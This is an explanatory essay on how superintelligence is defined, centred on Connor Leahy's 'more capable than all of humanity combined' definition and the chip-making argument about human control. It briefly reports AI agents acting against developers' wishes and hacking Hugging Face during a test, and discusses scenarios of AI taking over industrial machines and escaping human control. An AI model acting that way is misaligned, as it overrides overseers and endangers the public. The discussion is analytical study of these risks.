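# Superintelligence as a system more capable than all of humanity combined: the computer chip example and the question of human control

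## The claim and where it comes from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans at virtually every task. Writers disagree about how much more capable it would have to be and which humans to compare it with. Many compare it with the cleverest individuals. Some reserve the word for a system more capable at all relevant tasks than all of humanity combined, which can be called the humanity-level definition. Computer chips help show how demanding this definition is. No individual can make a modern chip, but the world economy produces them through the coordinated work of many thousands of people. A system more capable than all those people combined should be able to make chips by itself, and it is hard to see how people could control it.

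Connor Leahy gave both the definition and the chip example within about a minute of each other in *Algorithmic Cancer*, an interview with Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification, released on 25 June 2025. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, which built open-source language models, and at the time he ran Conjecture, a company working on controllable AI. He is now US Director of ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Hagens's background is in ecology and energy, and his questions tend to be about materials and power supplies.

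When Hagens asked for definitions, Leahy said that people disagree even about what "AI" means, so he would make up his own for the podcast. He defined AI as software that does things people do not know how to write as code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in his definition, can do anything a human can do on a computer, at least as well and in a reasonably similar time. It could have a robot body but does not need one. He also offered what he called a cuter version, that AGI has whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack, since humans build nuclear bombs and go to the moon, while chimpanzees, with nearly the same genes, do not. He defined artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system "more competent at all relevant tasks than all of humanity put together". According to The Great Simplification's transcript, he added that it would be more capable than the economy and more capable than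 all states combined.

Leahy used the chip as evidence that very capable systems are possible. He argued that humans show that a generally intelligent system can exist, and that the economy, which builds complex semiconductors (chips), shows that a system can do what no single human can. Hagens agreed that the economy can do this as long as it has copper, silicon, international supply chains and peace. Leahy conceded that his model was very simplified and should not be taken literally. But he said that if a system could extract and refine materials, develop new blueprints and build new factories, one should expect it to be able to make semiconductors, whether it consisted of silicon chips and robots or of humans.

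That reply is hard to dispute, mainly because its "if" assumes so much. Hagens had pointed to things that a chip maker needs from outside, and Leahy assumed a system that could supply them itself, for example by mining its own copper. He gave no reason at that stage to think that an AI system could acquire all of these abilities, and Hagens kept returning to the issue. Later in the interview, Hagens remarked that an ASI would know it needed humans to procure its energy, and Leahy answered, "For a while." In December 2025 Hagens raised the issue again with Nate Soares, another prominent writer on extinction risk. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares described AIs that copy themselves, build their own infrastructure and never need to eat, and Hagens interrupted to say that they do need to eat, in the form of electricity.

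Others also compare AI with humanity as a whole. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an earlier essay, argued that AI systems could beat the entire species in a conflict. In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* interviewed Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, "smarter than all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us", and said it "would certainly count" as superintelligence. This leaves room for less capable systems to count as well. Leahy has since spoken more loosely. In the summer of 2026, in Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he described systems "vastly more competent than humans" on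 almost all relevant tasks and said that nobody knows where the line falls.

### Models, agents and copies

An AI model is the result of training, in which a computer adjusts an enormous collection of numbers over many examples until the numbers produce useful behaviour. Leahy says that developers grow these systems rather than write them, so no one can tell from the numbers why a model does what it does. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as software, websites or machines. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future "powerful AI" with every interface that a person working remotely has, including video, mouse and keyboard control, and the internet.

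Once a company has trained a model, it can run many copies of it on different machines at once. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimated that probably around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time. So "a system" in the humanity-level definition can be a workforce of many copies rather than one machine with one train of thought, and Tegmark's "cluster" allows for this. That makes the contest between one AI and eight billion people less lopsided than it sounds.

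Copying is also why Leahy expects ASI to follow soon after AGI. He asked listeners to imagine the best programmer in the world, never tired or bored, running as a hundred thousand copies that immediately share what each one learns. An AI as able as the smartest scientist, running at a thousand times human speed, would do more than two years of research in a day. Hagens objected that scientists have to go out and measure things, such as plankton in the ocean. Leahy agreed that this is true of some fields, but said AI development is a clear exception because AI is software. An AGI could therefore build a better AI, which could build an even better one. This is called recursive self-improvement. The argument is stronger for programming than for manufacturing, where someone or something has to move materials.

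The usual definition of AGI is close to Leahy's. According to *AGI*, a short survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the term commonly means a hypothetical system that does at least as well as people on the great majority of mental tasks. METR also quotes a 1997 definition that covers any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence, which would include those in a chip factory. But the standard for AGI is still one human. Like a single engineer, a single copy of such a system could not produce a chip from scratch, and writers disagree about whether a very large number of copies would together be more capable than humanity.

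No system met the humanity-level definition in December 2026, but AI had advanced a lot since Leahy's interview with Hagens. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, working with the company's model Claude. Soon afterwards Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported; he was comparing AI with the best humans, a lower bar than humanity combined. AI agents already work together with little supervision, sometimes against their developers' wishes. During one OpenAI test they hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of current training methods, forecasts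 that AI will start automating AI research the way it has already automated mathematics, and that billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything could soon follow. Some researchers are unpersuaded. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September that current systems were nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. AI's clearest successes so far have been in work done on computers, and it remains largely untested in mines and factories.

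### The argument in steps

Leahy was talking on a podcast and did not lay his reasoning out formally. Put in order, and with the conclusion about control made explicit, the argument runs like this:

1. ASI is more capable at every relevant task than all of humanity combined.
2. Humanity combined makes computer chips.
3. So ASI could make computer chips alone.
4. People cannot control something more capable than all of them together.
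5. So ASI would not be under human control.

Step 3, the conclusion of the chip argument, follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence. If making chips is a relevant task and humanity can do it, then a system that outperforms humanity at every relevant task can do it too. The argument does not depend on facts about mining, robots or factories. The substantive questions are therefore whether such a system can exist, what "alone" covers, and whether step 4 is true.

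The definition of superintelligence doesn't show that such a system could exist. A perpetual-motion machine would run forever by definition, and nobody can build one. The chip example usefully conveys how much a system would have to be able to do to count as superintelligent, but it gives no evidence that any system could do it. Leahy's appeal to the economy is a better reason to think one could. It shows that some physical arrangement of parts can make chips, and that the arrangement can be far more capable than any one of its members. But many of those parts are people, so the economy doesn't show that a system without people could make chips. It does show that making chips doesn't require a single mind of superhuman intelligence.

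The word "alone" does not appear in Leahy's definition, and how much the system would have to do depends on what it means. Humanity makes chips with existing mines, power stations and fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers). An AI system might be better than humanity at every task in the chain and still own none of this equipment. Perhaps "alone" means only that the system does the thinking and coordinating while people carry on with the physical work. It might instead mean that robots directed by the system run the existing plants. The most demanding reading is that the system could keep the whole chain going indefinitely after every human had gone, and Hagens's remark about copper and supply chains counts most against this one. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that takes control of existing industrial machines, uses existing robots to build better robot factories, and continues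 until it is self-sufficient. On that account, a system could need people to make chips at first, as long as it eventually reached the point where it didn't.

Step 3 comes from the definition, but step 4 is a separate claim about power. To explain the intuition behind it, Tegmark said in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) that humans keep tigers in cages because humans are smarter, and that a smarter species would by default be in charge of humans. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues write in *The Compendium* that people will be "powerless to control" such systems. One reader objected in the comments that a tiny man can control a giant dump truck from its cockpit, and saw no obvious reason why a powerful AI should not have one too.

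Counting "escaping human control" among the tasks at which ASI beats humanity would establish only that the system could escape if it tried. Leahy allows that such a system might not want to harm people. When Hagens suggested that something smarter might also be wiser and kinder, Leahy called that "totally possible" but complained that nobody knows how to make computers wise. On Modern CTO, he allowed that three generations of the best mathematicians, scientists and philosophers might work out how to control superintelligence. He seems to think that people cannot control such a system with what they know now. That claim is weaker than step 4, which has no time limit, but it is enough to support the policy he wants, a ban that lasts until somebody knows how to control superintelligence.

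## What "more capable than all of humanity combined" could mean

The chip argument begins by comparing one AI system with all of humanity combined, but many definitions of superintelligence set a standard that is easier to meet. A machine could be better than any person at every job people can do and still get less done than a few thousand people working together. Even a machine that did more total work than all of humanity could be unable to make a single chip.

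### Whom the machine has to beat

Early definitions compared the machine with individuals. The British mathematician Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so he expected an "intelligence explosion", the same recursive self-improvement that Leahy predicts. This reasoning has a gap, because teams design computers, and a machine that outdoes the cleverest member of a team may not outdo the whole team.

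The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared superintelligence with individual people. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from original science to getting on with people. It could be one computer or a network of computers, but the definition excludes companies and the scientific community. A note in the paper says that producing a new chip took about 400 engineers at the time, so no single brain in his comparison could have done it alone. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* refers instead to intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds". In a sceptical lecture on the book, Wilks (2019) noted that Bostrom concedes this is vague.

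The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human individually or all of them working together. The statement launched in October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) and has more than 70,000 signatures. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks" instead. The difference between "essentially all" and "most" matters for chips, since a system could outperform everyone at most cognitive tasks and still lack a few skills that a chip factory needs.

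Other writers have clearly meant humanity as a group, some of them long before Leahy. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote of systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". OpenAI had described ASI as more intelligent than all humans put together, and Fortune (2024) asked how ASI fit into the company's new five-level scale of AI progress, which ended with AI able to do the work of an organisation.

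Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish "superhuman" from "superintelligent" AI in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book. They call an AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. It might be only slightly better, and the best humans might still beat it at a few tasks. A superintelligent AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor "real-world groups of humans" can compete with it in any domain of practical importance. The book mostly treats the words as synonyms, because Yudkowsky and Soares think even a merely superhuman AI could cause human extinction.

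Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, defines both terms in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reserves "full" AGI for a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts, which no human can do. He compares it to a large collection of top experts combined, and asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know rolled into one tireless person who speaks a hundred languages. Superintelligence outperforms "collective human expertise", whether in generality, quality, speed or some other way. Because any one of these advantages is enough, a system that was no wiser than the experts but much faster would qualify. Aguirre writes in the full essay that such systems could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole.

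### Google DeepMind's bar

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by current and former Google DeepMind staff, gives a much more detailed definition. To count as ASI, a system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and learning available in 2010. It must do so in about a tenth of the time or less, and on virtually all tasks in all domains of human activity. This excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. The system can be a collective of millions of copies.

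At the low end, 10,000 experts working for ten years would put in 100,000 expert-years, and the system has one year to do better. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, but it is only about one in every 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today. With 50,000 experts, the total would be 500,000 expert-years, and the group would still be only about one person in 160,000.

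If only the number of people mattered, a system could meet this standard and still be far less capable than all of humanity combined. But Genewein and colleagues have an idealised group of experts in mind. They mean the best that people recruited from the whole human population could achieve, in a group of the most effective size or through one brilliant individual if that works better. No real project can choose from every expert on Earth. In pure mathematics, where a millionth helper would add very little, outperforming this group could be almost as hard as outperforming everyone. Manufacturing is different, because more people with more machines can usually make more.

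The 2010 cut-off also makes the bar strange for chips. If the task were to make one of today's best chips, the experts would have to start with the fabs of 2010 and reinvent most of what the industry has learned since. They might fail, and a system could then beat them with a chip much worse than those already on sale. Genewein and colleagues also leave robotics predictions out of their report. Their bar mainly measures thinking, but making chips takes physical work too.

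They considered an alternative definition, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with help from a large group of humans. For example, if a grandmaster's advice never improves a chess program's play, the grandmaster is obsolete in this sense. This bar could be much higher than the one they adopted, because people who use AI might keep contributing something useful long after the system had overtaken any group working with 2010 technology.

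Genewein and colleagues set this definition aside partly because its bar might be so high and partly because they think people could misunderstand it to mean that humans would be obsolete. Even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, instead expects the human in a human–machine team to become "a useless bottleneck" and eventually lose control. The risk of misunderstanding seems a better reason to rename the definition than to drop it. For chips, the definition has an advantage because it comes closer to what "alone" means. A system that outperforms 10,000 experts at designing chips might still do better with their advice.

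### The Legg–Hutter score

The DeepMind bar is deliberately informal, but it is based on a mathematical definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both co-wrote the DeepMind report, had published years earlier in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The paper describes an agent that takes turns with an environment. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, it is best to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a few rounds and guess differently.

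An agent's score is its expected success across all such environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that turns everything seen so far into a next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment. Its rewards determine what the goal is.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
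- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
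- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for every environment in E, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's score.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They argue that expecting 10 is part of being intelligent, so an agent should get more credit for doing well in simple worlds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

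The score does help with the question of humanity combined. It puts every agent on one continuous scale, with no natural line where superintelligence begins, which is why Genewein and colleagues draw theirs informally. It also ignores how an agent works inside, so a company or humanity as a whole could in principle have a score if it took in observations and chose actions as one body. A narrow machine such as Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, considering every possible environment. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would have to use K, which no computer can calculate in general.

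For the same reason, nobody can work out an exact score for a real system. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a human would score either, and wondered whether some learning programs might do nearly as well. Yampolskiy went further and argued that, by this kind of average, an agent combining all the AI abilities of 2020 would outperform any individual person, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole seen as a single agent". That is a guess, but it shows that comparing a machine with individuals and comparing it with humanity can lead to opposite conclusions.

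A deeper problem for the chip argument is that the score is an average, while Leahy's definition requires the system to win at every relevant task. Suppose there were only three environments, two simple ones that take 2 and 3 bits to describe, and a third, chip-making, that takes 12. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4,096. Suppose also that the machine gets full marks in the simple environments and zero at making chips, while humanity gets 0.9 in each simple environment and full marks for chips. The machine scores 0.375 and humanity about 0.338, so the machine wins without being able to make a chip. A realistic description of chip-making would take far more than 12 bits, so chips would count for even less in the real score. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and their own bar covers "virtually all" tasks.

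### Four readings of "combined"

"More capable than all of humanity combined" can mean at least four things:

- Best individual: the system is better at each task than whichever person is best at it.
- Best group: it is better at each task than the best group of people that anyone could assemble.
- Existing humanity: it is better than humanity as people have actually organised themselves, with their current firms, governments and quarrels.
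- Total work: it can supply more work than all people put together.

Suppose three people make clocks. Ada cuts gears, Ben makes springs and Cleo assembles the parts. Each has mastered one of these skills and is hopeless at the other two, so none of them can make a clock alone. Each job takes one day per clock. If all three worked at once and passed the parts along, they could finish a clock every day. In practice, they finish only one a week because they argue about money.

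One machine, the all-rounder, can do each of the three jobs in 0.8 of a day, so it makes a clock in 2.4 days. Another, the gear-cutter, cuts gears exactly as well as Ada but can do nothing else. The table compares these machines with the three people, measuring total work in days of a skilled person's labour.

| | Best individual | Best group | Existing group | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One all-rounder | Yes, faster at every job | No, 0.42 clocks a day against 1 | Yes, about 3 clocks a week against 1 | No, 1.25 days' work per day against 3 |
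| 100 gear-cutters | No, only equal to Ada | No, they make no clocks | No, they make no clocks | Yes, 100 days' work per day against 3 |
| Three all-rounders | Yes | Yes, 1.25 clocks a day against 1 | Yes | Yes, 3.75 days' work per day against 3 |

One all-rounder can make a clock by itself because it has all three skills, even though it is less productive than the three people at their best. Similarly, a system more capable than humanity combined at every relevant task could make chips alone, but a less capable system might also be able to. The hundred gear-cutters do more than thirty times as much work as the three people but never finish a clock, because they lack the other two skills. The chip argument therefore fails if "more capable" only means more total work.

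The best-individual reading depends on what counts as a task. If cutting gears, making springs and assembling clocks are separate tasks, a machine that beats the best person at each has all the skills it needs to make a clock, as long as it can also combine those tasks into a plan. If making a clock is a single task and no individual can do it alone, a machine could beat the best individual by making one bad clock. A comparison with individuals therefore sets almost no standard for products that no individual can make, such as modern chips.

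For larger products, the amount of work also matters. If a product took 100,000 person-years, a single all-rounder working at the same 0.8 rate would need 80,000 years, which is too slow to be useful as a manufacturer, even with every skill. Copies could solve this, as the three all-rounders do, if they have equipment and the work can be shared among them. For something as large as the chip industry, a system would need both the full range of skills and enough copies, whichever reading one prefers.

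Leahy's definition best fits the existing-humanity reading, since he added that ASI would be more capable than the economy and all states combined. Yudkowsky and Soares also meant existing humanity by "real-world groups". Genewein and colleagues chose the best group but limited its size and technology. Without those limits, the best group would be the hardest of these three opponents to beat, because ideally organised people can always do at least as well as the same people do now.

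AI may surpass humanity most easily in total work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI, which accounts for better chips, more spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. After ten more years of this growth, ten billion copies of an AI could run for every one that can run today, which is more copies than there are people. They don't assume that the trend will last, and more advanced AIs might need much more computing power per copy. But AI could pass humanity in total work through the number of copies alone, without any copy becoming cleverer or learning the skills it lacks.

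### Whether ability is too uneven to compare

One objection is that intelligence has no single scale on which a machine could be "above" humanity. Aguirre makes this point about AGI, arguing that people differ enormously in what they are good at and that intelligence has many dimensions, across which an AI's strengths may be distributed quite differently. A machine could be far ahead of people in some dimensions and well behind in others, so judging it more capable overall would require deciding how much each one counts.

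The humanity-level definition avoids that decision by requiring the system to be better at every relevant task. If one runner beats another at every distance, nobody needs to decide whether sprints matter more than marathons. But a system doesn't qualify if people still do better at even one relevant task, so a lot depends on which tasks count as relevant. The economist Noah Smith suggests in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, from his blog Noahpinion, that AI might never become much better than the most thoughtful people at choosing where to have lunch. If that task counts as relevant, there may never be a superintelligence under this definition.

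Smith himself uses a much lower standard. He argued in March 2026 that superintelligence had already arrived, because AI could do mental work that no person can, such as reading a whole scientific literature in minutes and being an expert in every subject at once. He accepted that AI was "jagged", meaning that people were still better at some tasks, but pointed out that humans are jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and his rabbit can tell sounds apart far better than he can, but nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent.

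AI's record has become more impressive since then, but it remains uneven. The recent achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the equations of fluid flow, a translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and improvements to the circuits in production chips. AI can do all of this work on a computer. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that AI could beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual contests but was "still spikey", with serious weaknesses.

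The AI that Smith describes is not superintelligent by Leahy's definition. Smith lists three things it would need before it could take control of the planet: lasting autonomy and memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the whole AI production chain, including chipmaking. He and Leahy disagree more about the word "superintelligence" than about what an AI would need to take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection differently in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an AI strongly superior to humans in only one or two respects might have a decisive advantage. The Spanish conquistadors, for example, dominated other peoples through relatively small advantages in technology and planning. This is a reasonable answer to whether an uneven AI could be dangerous, but it helps much less with manufacturing. A machine that worked a thousand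 times faster than Ada and Ben but could not assemble the parts would still need Cleo to make any clocks.

### Whether the bar keeps moving

People now work with AI, so the humanity that a system has to surpass becomes more capable each time AI improves. If "humanity" includes people's tools, and the new system counts as one of them, the humanity-level definition is impossible to meet, because humanity can do anything the system can do by giving it the job. Genewein and colleagues similarly point out that people could always match an ASI by building one and asking it to do the task.

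Their 2010 cut-off is meant to prevent this, since experts with 2010 technology and ten years to work could not build an ASI and have it solve the problem for them. Muehlhauser and Salamon's comparison with "biological humanity" and Bostrom's with the best "current" minds have a similar effect. A fixed date gives forecasters a standard that doesn't change, but it also makes the comparison less informative each year, because the people who have to deal with a superintelligence will have much better tools than people had in 2010.

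OpenAI, by contrast, builds the moving bar into its definition. Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy* quotes the opening of OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, which describes superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported only that the systems would outperform the smartest humans. Leaving out the assistance changes the definition a great deal. If the humans are assisted by an older AI, the bar rises whenever a better one comes out. If they are assisted by the superintelligence itself, it must do better alone than with them, which is a stricter test than human obsolescence, where people merely add nothing.

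The simplest way to fix the humanity-level definition is to leave the system being judged out of humanity's total and count everything else, including other AIs. This makes sense because the system's abilities add to humanity's only if the system does what people ask. The objection that nothing can be more capable than humanity plus its tools therefore assumes that people can control the system, so it can't be used as evidence that they can.

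## Whether companies, markets and humanity are already superintelligent

Leahy treats the economy as a single system that can make computer chips, although no person in it could make one alone. Some writers go further and call companies, markets or whole societies superintelligent. If they are right, people have long lived with superintelligence and survived, which would make an artificial one seem less alarming.

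### Bostrom's three forms

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at jobs that its members can split up and do in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't, just as humans can do things that other animals can't. The three forms start out good at different tasks, but Bostrom thinks each could eventually produce the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things.

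Companies, markets and scientific fields don't have the first form of superintelligence. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react as quickly as anyone else would, but the company may have spent months or years working out the procedures that put the employee there. A market price can't move before the fastest trader changes a bid, and a scientific field can take decades to change its prevailing view.

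Companies, markets and humanity all have collective intelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom defines collective superintelligence as a system that vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many very general domains. Humanity is one of those current systems, so neither it nor any company in it can qualify. This definition doesn't settle whether existing groups resemble what he is worried about.

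### The case that superintelligence is old

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence had existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligent because they have capabilities "that humans do not have on their own". One of his examples was Kaizen, a system used in Japanese factories after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own step. Managers could not teach every line worker everything about a car, so they had to bet on what mattered most.

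Weyl also stressed common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't realise that the others see it too until a child laughs. They can then act on it together.

Weyl's standard for superintelligence is very low. Two people who each remember half of a phone number would meet it, because together they can dial the number and neither could alone, but nobody would call the pair superintelligent. No company or country can meet Leahy's humanity-level definition, because whatever it can do is already part of what humanity can do. Weyl has a practical reason for his use of the word. He thinks engineers who picture superintelligence as a machine separate from people build less useful and more dangerous systems, because those systems lack human feedback.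 He could be right about this even if democracies aren't superintelligent.

A more worrying version of the idea treats companies as agents with their own goals. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, sets it out in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* before examining it. Corporations can reason about the world in general, outperform individuals at many cognitive tasks, and pursue profit, which isn't the same as what humanity wants. So they look like superintelligences with the wrong goals, and some people conclude that governments should control them much more tightly. An older blog post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, counts a group's computers as part of the organisation and argues that organisations have both preferences and a lot of power to achieve them. Its author had discussed this with Muehlhauser, who apparently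 objected that organisations are not as versatile as human beings. For example, a firm that makes excellent aircraft engines may have nothing to offer in music or medicine. This objection doesn't apply to humanity as a whole, which includes people who do all of these things.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also compare AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, but they don't call any of these superintelligent. They see all of these as technologies that help people use what other people know. A price, an election result or a figure for gross domestic product condenses a huge amount of information into something simple enough to act on, but loses a lot of detail. The loss can be serious, as when central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instabilities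 behind the 2008 crisis were building.

On this view, a market works only because the people in it can observe the world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals. Farrell and colleagues warn that it is easy to treat markets and states as if they were agents. In 2025 they gave the same warning about large AI models, saying that these were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and would remain so however much developers scaled them up. Farrell and Shalizi repeated this claim about AI in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), but it has become much harder to defend now that companies run the models as agents that pursue long tasks with little supervision. The point about markets doesn't depend on what AI can do, since an economy can make a computer chip without being an agent that wants one.

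### What extra people can't add

Yudkowsky argues against calling companies superintelligent in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He accepts that they are far better than individuals at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But he argues that if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it probably couldn't have played much better than its best player, so it would have lost to the world champion. In a real match, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a large group of people who chose their moves together.

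Yudkowsky thinks that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. A company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, which suggests that outsiders could see the mistake when the company couldn't. A company also can't think faster by hiring, because a thousand people thinking at once still think at human speed. It can't do much to redesign its members' brains either, so it has no obvious route to the recursive self-improvement that Good and Leahy expect of AI. A machine might be able to both speed up its thinking and redesign itself. It could also enlarge a single mind with very fast internal connections, whereas a company has to hire more people and have them talk to one another.

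AISafety.info makes a similar point about quality, suggesting that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Some simple probability shows what this depends on. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of finding an idea, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of ten thousand physicists has a one in ten thousand chance of having the idea, the group has about a 63% chance of success. If each has a one in ten million chance, the group's chance falls to about 0.1%, and if no average physicist could ever have the idea, it is zero however many join. The calculation leaves out collaboration, which might let people assemble an idea from parts that no one person would have found. It also assumes that the others would recognise the right answer.

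The example counts less against humanity than against a team of average physicists, because humanity included Einstein. A large population can find exceptional people as well as combine the work of ordinary ones. Even so, its achievements may grow much more slowly than its numbers. One commenter on the reading group's guide used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much. If that is right, total output hardly changed. The commenter blamed poor organisation, while others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments were fairly simple and each later one was much harder. These are rough estimates and recollections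 from a forum discussion, and they can't show which explanation is right.

The limits Yudkowsky describes also make it less reassuring that people have survived living with companies. Companies consist of humans, who might refuse to carry out a plan that would kill everyone, including themselves. Even tobacco companies, which he thinks have sometimes acted psychopathically, have that safeguard. An AI system has a similar safeguard only if its developers manage to build one.

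### What experiments on groups show

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century, and groups usually do better. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. Part of that advantage doesn't require teamwork, because if each person has a 30% chance of solving a problem, there is a 76% chance that at least one of four people will. But Shaw also found that when a group rejected a wrong suggestion, someone other than the proposer had usually spotted the mistake. In 1952, Taylor and Faust found that groups beat individuals at games like twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs.

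In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether some groups are better than others at nearly everything. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence. The researchers looked for the same pattern in groups, in two studies with 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, and then each group played checkers against a computer. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

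Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, within the 30–50% range typical of individual intelligence tests. In the first study, *c* had a correlation of 0.52 with performance at checkers, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in checkers performance that *c* accounted for, about 27%. Members' own intelligence was only weakly related to *c*. Across both studies, the correlation was 0.15 for the group's average intelligence and 0.19 for that of its cleverest member. Groups had higher *c* when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and when a few people didn't dominate the conversation.

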